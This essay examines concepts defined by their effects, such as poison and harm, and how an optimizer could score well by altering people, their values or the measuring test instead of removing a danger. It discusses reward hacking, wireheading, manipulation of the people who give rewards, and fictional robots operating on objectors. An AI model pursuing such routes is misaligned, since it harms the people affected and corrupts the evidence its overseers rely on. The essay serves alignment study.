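# Changing the person instead of the danger: how definitions of harm by effect invite manipulation

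## Concepts defined by their effects, and the case of poison

An effect-defined concept groups things by what they do to something else. "Poison" is the standard example. Whatever its chemistry, a substance is a poison if it harms a body that takes it in. "Addictive" and "offensive" work the same way. "Copper" does not, since a chemist can identify copper by examining only the metal. The definition of an effect-defined concept depends partly on the system affected, which may be a human body, a person's preferences or judgement, or a sensor.

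AI safety researchers are interested in such concepts because almost any instruction to avoid harm contains one. The instruction would go to an optimizer, a system that chooses actions by how well they score on an objective. If the score depends on an effect, the optimizer may be able to improve it by changing the affected system without reducing the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked through the case of poison in *Unnatural Categories*, an August 2008 essay.

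### Hemlock, cyanide and viper venom

Hemlock kills mainly through coniine, an alkaloid (one of a large family of nitrogen-containing compounds that plants make). Coniine blocks receptors through which nerves signal to muscles, so breathing fails. *The killer of Socrates*, a review of the compound, describes an 1898 experiment in which two researchers injected 10 to 20 milligrams under the skin of a frog. The frog went completely limp, and its muscles did not respond even when the researchers stimulated the nerves with electricity.

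Cyanide is much smaller, one carbon atom bound to one nitrogen atom, and does not affect that nerve-to-muscle link. It binds to an enzyme that cells need to use oxygen, so they suffocate even though the blood still delivers it, as the case report *Complete Recovery Following Intentional Potassium Cyanide Poisoning Despite Delayed Hydroxocobalamin Administration* explains. Viper venom is a mixture of tens to hundreds of components, according to *Viper Venom Phospholipase A2 Database*. Proteins and peptides make up more than 90% of it by weight, and the mixture varies with the snake's species, age, habitat and prey. *Neutralizing Effects of Small Molecule Inhibitors and Metal Chelators* reports that these proteins disrupt blood clotting and damage tissue, which puts the victim at risk of fatal internal bleeding.

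All of these poisons contain carbon and nitrogen, but so does bread. No chemical feature distinguishes the whole group from harmless things. Resemblance to something harmless is no guide either. Poison hemlock belongs to the carrot family, and *Acute Intoxication With Poison Hemlock (Conium maculatum)* describes its root as very similar to a carrot. Cyanide itself occurs in healthy mammals, and *Mass Spectrometric Analysis of Purine Intermediary Metabolism Indicates Cyanide Induces Purine Catabolism* notes that it acts as a signalling molecule there. As Yudkowsky puts it, somebody who merely looked at hemlock, cyanide, carrots and water would have little chance of guessing which belonged together. They could find out only by giving the substances to people and observing the effects.

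Lawmakers sometimes choose to define drugs by their effects. In *Chemistry World*, Andy Extance counted more than 560 recreational drugs that had come onto the market legally since the mid-2000s, as chemistry helped sellers stay ahead of narrower bans. Britain responded with the *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016*, which covers, with listed exemptions, any substance that can affect the mental functioning or emotional state of a person who consumes it by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Unlike a list of molecules, such a definition covers drugs that nobody has yet invented.

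### The four parts of the definition

Yudkowsky's definition, which he offers as a first approximation, runs like this: a substance X is fatally poisonous if and only if giving X to a human Y causes Y to enter a state classified as dead. It has four working parts, and every effect-defined concept has some counterpart to each:

- the **cause**, here the substance X;
- the **affected system**, here the human Y;
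- the **resulting state**, here death;
- the **test** that detects the state.

The test is easy to overlook because only the word "classified" in Yudkowsky's sentence refers to it. A person or an instrument has to classify Y as dead.

Under the *Hazardous Substances* chapter of the U.S. Code, a household product must carry the word "poison" if it is "highly toxic". It qualifies if, for example, a single oral dose of 50 milligrams or less per kilogram of body weight kills, within fourteen days, at least half of a group of ten or more white laboratory rats weighing between 200 and 300 grams each.

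Each part can vary while the others stay the same. The cause, for example, varies with dose. Paracelsus, the Swiss physician, wrote in 1538 that all things are poison and that only the dose makes the difference. Several of Yudkowsky's readers raised the same objection when he listed water and oxygen as "not poison", since enough of either will kill. He had anticipated part of the problem. Because a ton of carrots dropped on someone's head is also fatal, he had limited his definition to deaths from disrupted metabolism after doses too small to crush or choke. One reader correctly replied that water still qualifies, but this can be fixed by including the dose in the cause, as the American statute does. The amount matters for undisputed poisons too. *Divergent clinical outcomes after shared poison hemlock ingestion* reports on people who ate hemlock together and fared differently, probably because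 they had taken in different amounts. With cyanide, the chemical form and the route into the body also matter.

The affected system varies just as much. Eichstaedt, Antao and colleagues (2015), in *Positive selection of AS3MT to arsenic water in Andean populations*, studied the Colla, a people of northwestern Argentina who have lived for thousands of years with drinking water that contains twenty times the recommended maximum of arsenic. They argue that natural selection has acted on a gene that helps the body process arsenic. *Possible Positive Selection for an Arsenic-Protective Haplotype in Humans* reports that the protective version of the gene had a frequency of 68.7% in a town in the same highlands, against 50.5% in Peruvian groups and 14.3% in other Native American populations. The last figure is based on only 25 people, so the Peruvian comparison is more reliable. The protective version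 lowers the risk from arsenic but doesn't give immunity. Still, the population became less vulnerable over many generations while the water stayed the same.

One reader extended the point by observing that a poison fatal to a body of flesh would do nothing to an upload, a human mind copied onto a computer, running inside a robot. The substance would still be a poison to bodies. But "a human" would no longer name only one kind of affected system, so the definition has no fixed answer until somebody says which Y they mean. When MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Unnatural Categories*, put the essay up for a second discussion on LessWrong, a forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, another reader remarked that oxygen, a poison to much of what was then alive, once caused a major extinction.

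The same American statute defines its labels by different resulting states. A "highly toxic" substance must cause death, a "toxic" one need only be able to cause injury or illness, and a "corrosive" one must destroy living tissue by chemical action. Changing the chosen state moves thousands of products from one label to another without altering the products themselves.

A test can misidentify the state it is meant to detect. In *A case report of acute cyanide poisoning treated with lactate*, physicians treating a patient for cyanide poisoning tracked blood lactate because measuring cyanide directly is often impractical. Lactate is a reasonable stand-in because it rises when cells cannot use oxygen, but it also rises during sprinting. The rat trial is a stand-in too, and Congress allowed for it to be wrong by giving precedence to data on human experience where they point to a different result.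 That clause only helps if such data exist. A reader in the 2012 discussion pointed out that once people know a thing is poisonous they avoid it, so evidence about how it kills stops coming in. For a time scholars disputed whether Plato's account of Socrates' peaceful death by hemlock could be accurate, partly because people had used the name "hemlock" for several different plants.

### Where a value judgement enters

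So far the definition looks complicated but factual. Yudkowsky then questions the word "dead" by imagining two poisons. The first destroys one kidney, which is dangerous but not fatal, because a person can live on the other. The second kills nearly all the neurons in the brain but spares enough of the brainstem to keep the body breathing, as long as a hospital supplies nutrition. Most people would call the second poison fatal, yet both destroy an organ and leave a breathing body.

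Yudkowsky distinguishes the two substances on the grounds that people care far more about their brains than about their kidneys. They want to use the word "fatal" to decide which one to swallow if they must swallow one. A forecaster with no feelings in the matter would also draw a line somewhere nearby, because a body without a working brain behaves very differently from a body missing a kidney. Yudkowsky argues only that the wish to predict is not enough by itself to determine where the line goes.

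In the case of a patient Yudkowsky calls Terry, predicting the poison's effects is not enough to decide whether it killed her. It has turned most of her cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain on which thought depends, to fluid, but her body still breathes. Her name alludes to Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose husband and parents fought in court over whether to withdraw her life support. Yudkowsky says that if someone had removed Terry's brain and burned it, the person would certainly have died, whatever the body went on doing. Terry's actual condition lies somewhere between that and ordinary injury. A DNA test would show that she is human, but she would not answer if asked to solve a math problem. Neither fact settles whether the poison killed her or only damaged her until people agree on which facts count, which is a moral question that no further experiment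 on Terry can answer.

Yudkowsky calls a category "unnatural" when its boundary depends sensitively on the exact values of whoever draws it. With poison, values matter mostly in defining the resulting state, death. They also determine whose death matters. Under the American statute, rats die to show what would harm people, and nobody counts their deaths as the harm.

Some readers disliked the label. One suggested "unstable category" instead, because the problem is how much the boundary depends on other categories and values. Another, in the 2012 thread, objected that naturalness comes in degrees, and that an observer with a description of the agent and what it wants could construct such a category without sharing its values. Both points seem correct. An anthropologist can learn which foods a community considers unclean without sharing that belief. But the category then depends on an accurate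 account of a particular person's values, and those values can change.

### Useful for prediction, unsafe as a target

Machines might learn the concept of poison without much help because it may be a natural abstraction, a concept that many different learners would arrive at because the world makes it useful to all of them. John Wentworth, in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, describes abstraction as a summary of the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it. For example, an astronomer can predict a planet's path by treating its star as a single point with a certain mass, and the same summary works for a comet. Wentworth hypothesizes that most human concepts work like this, and that a wide range of minds, including artificial ones, converge on roughly the same set.

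"Poison" fits the description well. For nearly everybody outside the victim's body, the fact that a substance kills matters more than how it does so, because that fact is what helps them predict the ambulance, the inquest and the warning label. Even a learner indifferent to human life would need the concept to predict what people do. But learners don't always converge on the same concepts, since what they can observe also shapes the concepts they form. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one, and only the first develops a concept of blue. A machine with no record of what happens to bodies might lack the concept of poison in the same way, but a machine that learns from human writing has plenty of such records.

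Learning a concept, however, is different from pursuing it. An objective is the standard by which an optimizer ranks possible outcomes. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) points out that an objective has to refer to things in the optimizer's own model of the world. It uses the stock example of a machine built to maximize the number of paperclips, which can have that objective only if its model contains paperclips. Designers often supply the objective through a reward, a number the system receives after it acts that scores how well it did. In reinforcement learning, a system is trained by trying actions and adjusting itself so that those followed by higher reward become more likely.

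Yudkowsky uses the paperclip machine to show how a concept can pass every check and still fail as an objective. Its makers train it on paperclips and near misses such as staples until it sorts new examples as they would. Later, when it has far greater powers, its options include paperclip shapes the size of molecules. The makers would have rejected these after some thought, but the possibility never occurred to them and no training example ruled it out, so the machine fills the universe with molecular paperclips. One of the essay's readers explained that small disagreements about a word's boundaries do no harm when people use it to describe their surroundings, because every version picks out the same existing things. But people also have to convey those boundaries when they use the word to state a goal, because whoever carries out the goal may create new cases.

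An objective built on "poisonous" has more edge cases than one built on "paperclip", since the optimizer can produce new cases by changing the body or the test as well as the substance. The test is especially vulnerable if the machine learned the concept from people. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* makes this argument using trees. A system trained to predict human behaviour will learn how people decide that something is a tree, and a good enough fake fools that procedure. The system has much less reason to learn what a tree really is, because people act on what they take to be trees. With poison, the learned procedure would pass a slow toxin that no doctor thinks to look for.

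A commenter on that essay expected training with live human feedback to solve the problem, because a machine rewarded for cutting down a real tree would have to learn which things in the world are trees. The essay's author replied that the person giving the reward would apply the same procedure as before, and that the machine could cut down the tree and put up a papier-mâché one. Another commenter thought the human procedure might work well enough if nobody optimized very hard against it. The author found that plausible, and said the argument was about systems far more capable than people.

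## Thought experiments in which the person is changed instead of the danger

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, a contaminated well will make all 200 people in a village ill. An optimizer has to choose a plan. Each plan loses one point for every person harmed and further points for its cost, so doing nothing scores −200.

The optimizer has four other plans. It can purify the well (at a cost of 50), give the villagers a drug that makes them immune to the contaminant (10), give them a different drug that leaves them just as ill but stops them from minding (5), or alter the clinic's blood tests so that every sample looks healthy (1). Suppose that each plan works perfectly and has no side effects, and that villagers who feel ill trust how they feel over the clinic's results.

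The scores now depend on what "harmed" means. It could mean that a person's body is ill, that the person would report harm if asked, or that the blood test shows illness. The best score under each definition is in bold.

| Plan | Cost | Harm as bodily state | Harm as the person's own judgement | Harm as the test reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purify the well | 50 | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| Make people immune | 10 | **−10** | −10 | −10 |
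| Make people not mind | 5 | −205 | **−5** | −205 |
| Alter the blood tests | 1 | −201 | −201 | **−1** |

Purifying the well never ranks first, and increasing the penalty for harm does not change that. If each harmed person subtracted 1,000 points instead of 1, the same plans would still rank first, because they bring the number of harmed people to zero and so incur no penalty.

The definitions work better combined, so that a villager counts as harmed if any of the three signs is present. Making people not mind and altering the tests then score badly, even together (−206), because the villagers are still physically ill. Immunity still scores 40 points higher than purification, though this is less clearly a mistake.

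The result also depends on the costs. If purification cost 0.5, the optimizer would choose it under all three definitions, and an observer would have no reason to suspect a flaw. The flaw would appear only when another plan became cheaper, perhaps because the optimizer had become more capable.

### Rewarding machines for happy faces

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a design with this weakness in his 2001 magazine column *Super-intelligent Machines*. He wanted to give intelligent machines emotions rather than control them with laws like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, because laws are ambiguous and a clever machine might look for loopholes. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build the result permanently into much more intelligent machines, which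 would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative when they were not. These machines would also learn to predict future happiness and to value measures such as health and wealth.

Hibbard noted that a machine that maximized average happiness might be reinforced for causing the deaths of unhappy people. If nine people have a happiness of 8 and a tenth has a happiness of 2, the average is 7.4, and it rises to 8 when the tenth person dies. He suggested a mother's love as a better model, since a mother values each child and puts her effort where it is most needed. He did not mention that a machine might leave everyone alive and alter them.

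Yudkowsky criticized the plan in a draft book chapter, asking whether it would end with a galaxy full of tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognize expressions better than people do, so such pictures would not fool it. In *Two draft papers*, an email to several discussion lists, Yudkowsky (2006) answered that greater intelligence would not help, because counting the pictures as smiles is a mistake only by the standard of what the programmers intended. As with the molecular paperclips, no training example would have ruled out the pictures, and once the machine could make them, their number would outweigh any frowns from the programmers.

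In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky also supposes that the machine has learned the right concept of a smile, unlike a machine that makes molecular faces. It counts as smiles exactly the human expressions that Hibbard would. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work. Once it has the technology to rebuild bodies, it can wire people's faces into a permanent smile and then make copies, without misclassifying anything. A smile indicates happiness much as a blood test indicates illness, except that the smile is part of the person being measured.

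### Asking the person

Hibbard had already revised his plan in 2004 to rely on people's agreement. One set of learning processes would learn to recognize humans and their happiness, and would be reinforced whenever the people it currently recognized agreed with it. Another set would learn how to behave, and would be reinforced by the happiness the first set recognized. Hibbard thought this was safer than a fixed recognizer because the world keeps changing, especially under the influence of intelligent machines.

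Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two versions. *Magical Categories* argues that a machine could satisfy the new version by mass-producing things that resemble programmers and say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

Yudkowsky's essay on poison ends with a similar exchange. An imagined opponent proposes that a paperclip machine should ask him whether something is a paperclip and see whether he says yes. Yudkowsky replies that this is harder than it looks and offers only the words "Ask", "me", and "say 'Yes'" as a hint.

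He leaves the reader to work it out, but the words match the parts of his definition of poison. Asking is the cause, which the machine controls by choosing the wording, the moment and what to leave out. "Me" is the affected system, which the machine could drug, persuade or operate on. Saying "yes" is the resulting state, and whatever detects the word is the test. The machine could get a "yes" by making a threat or playing a recording of the word.

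One of the essay's readers pointed out that the machine also needs a way to identify "me". Suppose it uses a DNA sequence, rough brain scans and records of the person's life. A rival machine might then simulate vast numbers of beings who fit that description and desperately want pebbles sorted into heaps, and the first machine would help sort them. Another reader proposed that the machine should model his brain molecule by molecule and work out from that what is right. This would settle which "me" he meant, but the machine would still need a way to infer a person's values from their brain.

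### Surgery on the person who gives the reward

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) quotes his 2001 plan and concedes that it may cause machines to alter humans so that they express more happiness. A drawing in the book shows a machine being rewarded for helping a person. The machine then performs brain surgery on the person, after which it is rewarded whether or not it helps. Hibbard treats this as a form of wireheading, in which a system secures its reward without doing what its designers wanted to reward. He notes that the AI theorist Marcus Hutter had raised the possibility in 2005 that an advanced AI might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it.

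The problem also arises in systems that don't read faces. Hibbard considers one that learns a detailed model of each person and uses it to rate a possible future between 0 and 1, as that person would. He writes the rating as *u<sub>d</sub>*(*z′*)(*h<sub>d</sub>*(*z′*)), where *z′* is a possible future, *h<sub>d</sub>*(*z′*) is what person *d* experiences in it, and *u<sub>d</sub>*(*z′*) represents the values *d* holds by then. The system tries to raise the average rating across everyone.

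Because the formula uses both *d*'s future experience and *d*'s future values, the system can raise a rating in two ways. It can improve what *d* experiences, as purifying the well would, or it can change *d*'s values so that *d* rates the same experience more highly, as the drug that makes villagers not mind would. Hibbard's fix is to rate future experiences by the values people hold now.

The system could also change whose ratings enter the average. Hibbard points out that if the average excluded people once they died, the system might raise it by causing the deaths of those who gave low ratings, much as he had feared in 2001. If the average included people who did not yet exist, the system might raise it by creating some who were easy to please.

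*Value learners & wireheading* suggests a simple check for such flaws. It describes a machine whose only task is to flag every 9 in a collection of handwritten digits, and which learns from human feedback what counts as a correct flag. The check is to imagine that the machine also had a magic button that could rewrite human brains. If pressing the button would raise the machine's expected score, the design is faulty, even though the task is harmless and no such button exists. The flaw is called an influence incentive, which means that the best-scoring behaviour under an objective changes the person who does the judging. Theorists have since proved when such an incentive exists for some kinds of design.

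Designers often have good reason to let the score depend on what the system will learn later. The same essay describes a drone delivering a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. If the drone scored its plans only by its present goals, finding out where the customer was would not raise the score. It has to score them by the goals it will have after finding out. A system that learns what people want similarly has to score its plans by what it will learn, but its actions may also change what people want.

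### An early version in fiction

Jack Williamson, an American science fiction writer, imagined this kind of surgery more than fifty years before Hibbard's plan, in his story "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, July 1947). Robots called humanoids arrive in a small town under a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They begin by removing dangers: they take over the driving and cooking, and confiscate knives, needles and a boy's football. They also take away novels about unhappy people, and then sweets, because being even slightly overweight shortens life.

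The townspeople become safe and miserable. The main character, Underhill, has a daughter who had hoped to be a great musician, but she gives up the violin because she will never play as well as the machines. The humanoids also treat unhappiness. Their inventor, Sledge, says many people needed "brain surgery, drugs, and hypnosis" to be happy under the Prime Directive. He describes a man who came to kill him and set people free. After an operation, the man lay in bed with a silly grin, whispering that he liked the humanoids.

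When Sledge tries to change the directive, the humanoids stop him, because he built them to protect it from interference. Years later they operate on him as well. They tell Underhill that they removed a brain tumour that gave Sledge hallucinations, including the belief that he disliked the Prime Directive. Sledge, the one person who knew what the directive was supposed to achieve, wakes up no longer able to explain it and thinking that whoever designed the humanoids did a wonderful job.

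The humanoids go to great lengths to remove real dangers and operate on people who still object, whereas the optimizer at the well looks for an easy way out. In the final scene Underhill, terrified, assures his humanoid driver that he is perfectly happy and doesn't need an operation. This time the person himself falsifies the evidence of how he feels. Once people know what follows from a complaint, a cheerful answer is weak evidence of their feelings, even if nobody has altered their brains.

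### Why vaccination is different

It can still be right for a machine to protect people by changing them. Vaccines leave the virus in the world and change people's bodies instead, and most people welcome them. If the immunity drug in the well example were safe and lasting, a sensible village council might well choose it and spend the 40 points it saved on something else.

The other two plans also have acceptable counterparts. A doctor who relieves a dying patient's pain changes how the patient experiences an illness that remains. A technician who recalibrates a faulty blood test changes only the reading. These changes can't be wrong in themselves, and an optimizer that avoided them completely would practice medicine very badly.

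A definition of harm based only on people's final bodily state could not distinguish good changes from bad ones either. Eichstaedt and colleagues credit natural selection with protecting the Colla from arsenic. Selection works because people without the protective gene leave fewer descendants. A drug might produce the same resistance in an afternoon, but nobody would regard the two methods as equally good.

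To distinguish immunity from not minding, a definition would have to name what people want to protect, separately from their reaction to losing it. Immune villagers can work and look after their children as before, while villagers who no longer mind are just as ill, but without the discomfort that would have sent them to a doctor.

The definition would also need a judgement that the change did not produce. Villagers can consider the immunity drug beforehand and decide whether they want it. If they are still glad of it a year later, that is further evidence for the drug, because it acts on the immune system and not on opinions about drugs. The drug that makes people not mind produces the approval that the optimizer would use to judge it. The would-be assassin's praise for the humanoids is worthless as evidence for the same reason. The definition lacks an anchor, a standard for judging harm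 that is meant to stay fixed when the optimizer changes the affected system.

The definition must also cover everyone the plan affects. The immunity drug protects the 200 villagers but not a traveller who stops for a drink. Suppose 50 travellers will use the well and the score counts them too. Immunity then scores −60 and purification still scores −50, so purification wins. With fewer than 40 travellers, immunity would win again. The anchor does not settle whether that is acceptable, because the answer depends on how to weigh one person's harm against somebody else's costs.

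Asking people beforehand also has limits. Someone may refuse a vaccine because of a false rumour and later be glad that a friend changed their mind. A baby has no opinion to consult. Hibbard expects people to become richer, more intelligent and better educated, and their values to change as they do. He thinks they would see it as a catastrophe if AI systems kept serving their old values, and asks whether anyone today would want the world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. Always following a person's earlier preferences risks lock-in, which means holding people to preferences they might rightly have revised. A good definition would have to allow the friend's persuasion and rule out the humanoids' surgery, even though both change the person's mind.

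### The limits of invented cases

The well example shows that each of its three definitions is unsafe when the optimizer has certain options. It provides no evidence about how often real systems would have such options or what those options would cost. The costs in the example are assumed, and with different costs the optimizer would purify the well.

Readers can also mistake vivid stories for evidence. *Magical Categories* retells one about US Army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. After training on 100 photographs, half with tanks, the network correctly classified another 100. In the Pentagon's tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky says that he never found an original source for the story and that it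 may not be true. The story still illustrates how a system could pass a test for the wrong reason, but it should not count as a real case.

In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore objects more broadly that widely discussed scenarios of this type, in which a machine built to be friendly does something terrible, involve machines so incoherent in their basic logic that they are extremely implausible. He thinks such a machine would most likely notice the incoherence in its design and modify itself to become more stable, and probably safer.

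This does not help with the well optimizer, which is coherent: it picks the plan with the highest score. The score conflicts with what the designer wanted, but the optimizer has no reason to treat that as an error. Yudkowsky made the same point to Hibbard in 2006, arguing that a machine does not get to review its code and reject it if it does the wrong thing, because the machine is the code.

Loosemore's objection has more force when the imagined machine understands people well, as one capable of brain surgery presumably would. Such a machine could know that the surgery would horrify its designers. Whether it would act on that knowledge or try to raise its score depends on how engineers built and trained it, and researchers can answer that question only by studying actual systems.

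## Philosophical arguments about standards that move with the person

People can get used to things that once distressed them. Whether those things then stop being harmful depends on whose reactions the word "harmful" refers to. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly in work on moral words, poverty and farm animals.

### Harm as a power to produce a response

John Locke held that colours and tastes are powers in objects to produce sensations in us, and David Hume compared vice and virtue to them. Philosophers now call accounts of this kind response-dependent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* entry gives a general schema, which for harm would read:

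> x is harmful if and only if x is disposed to produce response R in subjects S under conditions C.

The definition of poison fits this schema, with death as R. In moral philosophy, R is more often a feeling or attitude, such as distress or disapproval.

Without some limits, everything fits the schema. For example, a shape is square if and only if a perfect detector of squares would perceive it as square, but that doesn't explain what a square is. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, suggests restricting the subjects to beings that actually exist, or even to actual human beings. That restriction still doesn't specify which human beings, or at what time.

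In an invented town beside an airport, night flights distress all 1,000 residents in 1990. By 2020 the flights are just as loud, but nobody is distressed. Of the original residents, 600 have got used to the noise, and the other 400 have sold their houses to people who sleep through it. Here R is distress and C is an ordinary night at home. If S means whoever lives in the town at the time, the flights were harmful in 1990 and are harmless in 2020. The airport could have reached the same result sooner by giving the residents sedatives. If S means the residents as they were in 1990, the flights are still harmful in 2020, because they would still distress those people.

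Vallentyne calls the first kind of account non-rigid, because the relevant reactions vary with the time and place of whatever is being judged. He thinks such an account gives badly wrong verdicts when people's reactions go wrong. Suppose some change in the atmosphere led a whole society to approve of torture for fun. On a non-rigid account, torture for fun would be permissible there. Most people would say that the society had become depraved and that its approval was irrelevant. Vallentyne allows that the account might still be a fair way to assess the torturers from their own point of view. The account could also be based on how a better-informed and more benevolent version of the society would react. But as long as that version depends partly on what the society is actually like, the standard can still change with the society.

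### Fixing the subjects with "actually"

David Lewis faced a similar problem with value. Lewis (1999) argues in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, that values are whatever we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He then has to say who "we" are. Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, quotes Lewis's worry that we might have been disposed, even under ideal conditions, to value "seasickness and petty sleaze" above all else. It seems wrong that this would have made them valuable.

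One remedy is rigidification, which makes "we" refer to people as they actually are, even when the conversation is about a situation in which people are different. The word "actually" often works this way. In "If taxes had been lower, people would have had more money than they actually have", it refers to the real world from inside an imagined one. Martin Davies and Lloyd Humberstone analysed the logic of the word in 1980. To cover changes over time as well, the definition has to fix a moment, so that S becomes people as they actually are now. The definition can then imply that slavery would remain immoral even if everyone came to accept it, a conviction that *Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation* (2020) takes to be part of our notion of morality.

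Vallentyne compares "wrong" with "water" to explain the role of people's responses. People might first pick out water as the clear stuff they drink and that flows in rivers. If they use the word for whatever has that stuff's chemical structure, then water is H₂O, and it would still be H₂O if the rivers ran with something else. In the same way, the distress of the 1990 residents picks out some feature of the flights, such as noise above a certain level at night. From then on, being harmful is having that feature, and later reactions make no difference. Vallentyne concludes that rigid accounts are really a form of objectivism. People's responses explain how the word got its meaning, but they no longer help determine what is wrong.

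If the residents of 1990 define harm by its effect on "people as they actually are now", the standard is fixed to them, and no sedative handed out later could make the flights harmless. But the residents of 2020 can use the same definition to refer to themselves. They can say that the flights are harmless, that they were harmless in 1990 too, and that the people who lay awake were oversensitive. Their standard is as rigid as the earlier one, so choosing between the two looks arbitrary.

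Vallentyne does not press this objection, but he supplies its premise in a note. If the standard is tied to whoever is speaking, "wrong" behaves like "I" or "now", and "Abortion is wrong" can express different claims when people assert it at different times. He also lists Lewis, Mark Johnston and Michael Smith as defenders of rigid accounts, but Koons reports that Lewis thought the "trick of rigidifying" hindered the expression of the worry more than it removed it. Two cases help show why. A rigid definition implies that petty sleaze would not be valuable in some other world where people valued it. But if we turned out to be those people ourselves, "as we actually are" would refer to lovers of sleaze, and the same definition would make sleaze valuable.

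Vallentyne mentions one possible solution, which is to make all later speakers defer to the reactions of the people who first used the word "wrong". That would give everyone the same standard, but it would not justify choosing those people, since they may well have thought slavery permissible.

A more ambitious reply is that the choice of group would not matter if all groups reacted alike under ideal conditions, with full knowledge and vivid imagination. Koons doubts that they would, because upbringing and earlier moral beliefs would still shape each person's reactions. Under those conditions, someone committed to animal rights would probably still condemn eating animals, while someone else might accept painless killing for food. Removing people's earlier moral beliefs would leave their reactions too crude to settle much, and requiring them to hold the correct beliefs would be circular. Koons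 calls the neutral starting point "the myth of the innocent disposition". His argument doesn't prove that people would disagree about everything, since they might well agree about torture for fun but disagree about night flights.

Someone could also accept that every group judges by its own standards but deny that this is a reason to abandon those standards. People in 1990 have to decide about the airport with the values they have, and those values are not mistaken just because others could defend different values in the same words. This seems right, but people on sedatives could defend their standards in the same way, so the reply does not help us distinguish a change of mind from tampering.

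Koons would stop using people's responses to determine what is right, but would keep them as evidence of it. He points out that the same teasing can be harmless to a thick-skinned person and cruel to a sensitive one. The rule against cruelty is the same for both, but what counts as cruelty depends on the person. This handles the airport town better than either version of S. The newcomers who sleep soundly have no complaint, and the rule that protected light sleepers in 1990 still protects any who move in later. But this leaves open where the rule comes from. Koons suggests that people who care about one another would work out rules that protect everyone's well-being or autonomy, but they would still have to decide what well-being is. Rigidification can keep a standard fixed once people have chosen it, but they need some other reason to choose the reactions of 1990 over those of 2020.

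### Preferences that adapt to deprivation

One possible reason is that some of the 600 residents who got used to the noise may have done so because they could not afford to leave. Preferences formed in response to what is available are called adaptive preferences. In the standard case, according to Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, people scale back their desires to fit what is possible.

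In 1983 the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes to describe one way preferences adapt to circumstances. The fox cannot reach the grapes, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, for Elster, this happens unconsciously, to escape the discomfort of wanting something unattainable. If preferences were all that counted, fencing off the vines would not harm the fox. But the fox lost interest only because the grapes were out of reach, so his indifference cannot show that keeping them from him was fair.

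The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worry about people who have learned from long deprivation to ask for little. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti seems to have thought that abuse was painful and bad but something women had to put up with. She came to think of it as a violation of her rights only later. She eventually left, and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police.

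Vasanti is a less clear example than the fox because she never came to like what was happening to her. If R is pain, the abuse counts as harmful on any choice of S, but if R is a complaint to the police, it doesn't count as harmful until she changed her mind. Some apparent cases of adaptation may therefore involve people who still mind a great deal but have stopped expecting anyone to help. A better choice of R would identify the harm in those cases without overruling anybody's preferences, though it would not help with someone who, like the fox, really has stopped wanting what they can't have.

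Elster and Nussbaum give different reasons for discounting such a person's contentment. Elster objects to how the preference was formed, since a preference produced by a lack of options is not autonomous. His account does not refer to an objective notion of well-being. Nussbaum also looks at what the preference is for. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she defends a list of central human capabilities, things that every person should be able to do or be, including many that people through the ages have preferred to deny to women. On her view, some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy.

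The two tests can give different results. Suppose a girl of fifteen with every opportunity to study decides, after much thought, to leave school and join a religious order. Her preference passes Elster's test, but someone using a list that includes education might still object. A prisoner who comes to love reading because there is nothing else to do fails Elster's test, but few people would want to change that. Adjusting one's desires to circumstances is often sensible, and Breakey observes that few commentators would dismiss adaptive preferences altogether.

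Critics reply that discounting people's preferences is paternalistic. One common response to adaptation is to count only the desires people would have if they met some stricter requirement, such as being well informed. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* warns that this encourages policies that override what people want. A stricter requirement also moves the desires that count further from those people have. The same article notes that Sen and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein turn instead to democratic deliberation, which lets people revise their preferences in discussion with others. However, the people whom deprivation has made quietest may also speak least in those discussions.

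The charge of paternalism is strongest against acting on people's behalf against their will. A government could refuse to treat Vasanti's silence as proof that all was well and still leave the decision to her, for instance by funding a shelter and telling her about her rights. If she stayed after that, her choice would be better evidence of what she wanted. So the argument from adaptation gives a reason to distrust contentment produced by deprivation, but it doesn't by itself justify deciding for the person.

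### Being glad afterwards

Vasanti's later views seem more trustworthy than her earlier ones. However, the American philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) argues in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* that it is a mistake to judge people by what they will think once a change is complete, even when the later view is sincere and reasonable.

Harman first describes having to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She knows that if she works, she will be glad of it tomorrow, and that looks like a good reason to work. But a fourteen-year-old deciding whether to conceive a child can also predict that she would love the child and be glad she had him, and that prediction would be a poor argument for having a baby at fourteen.

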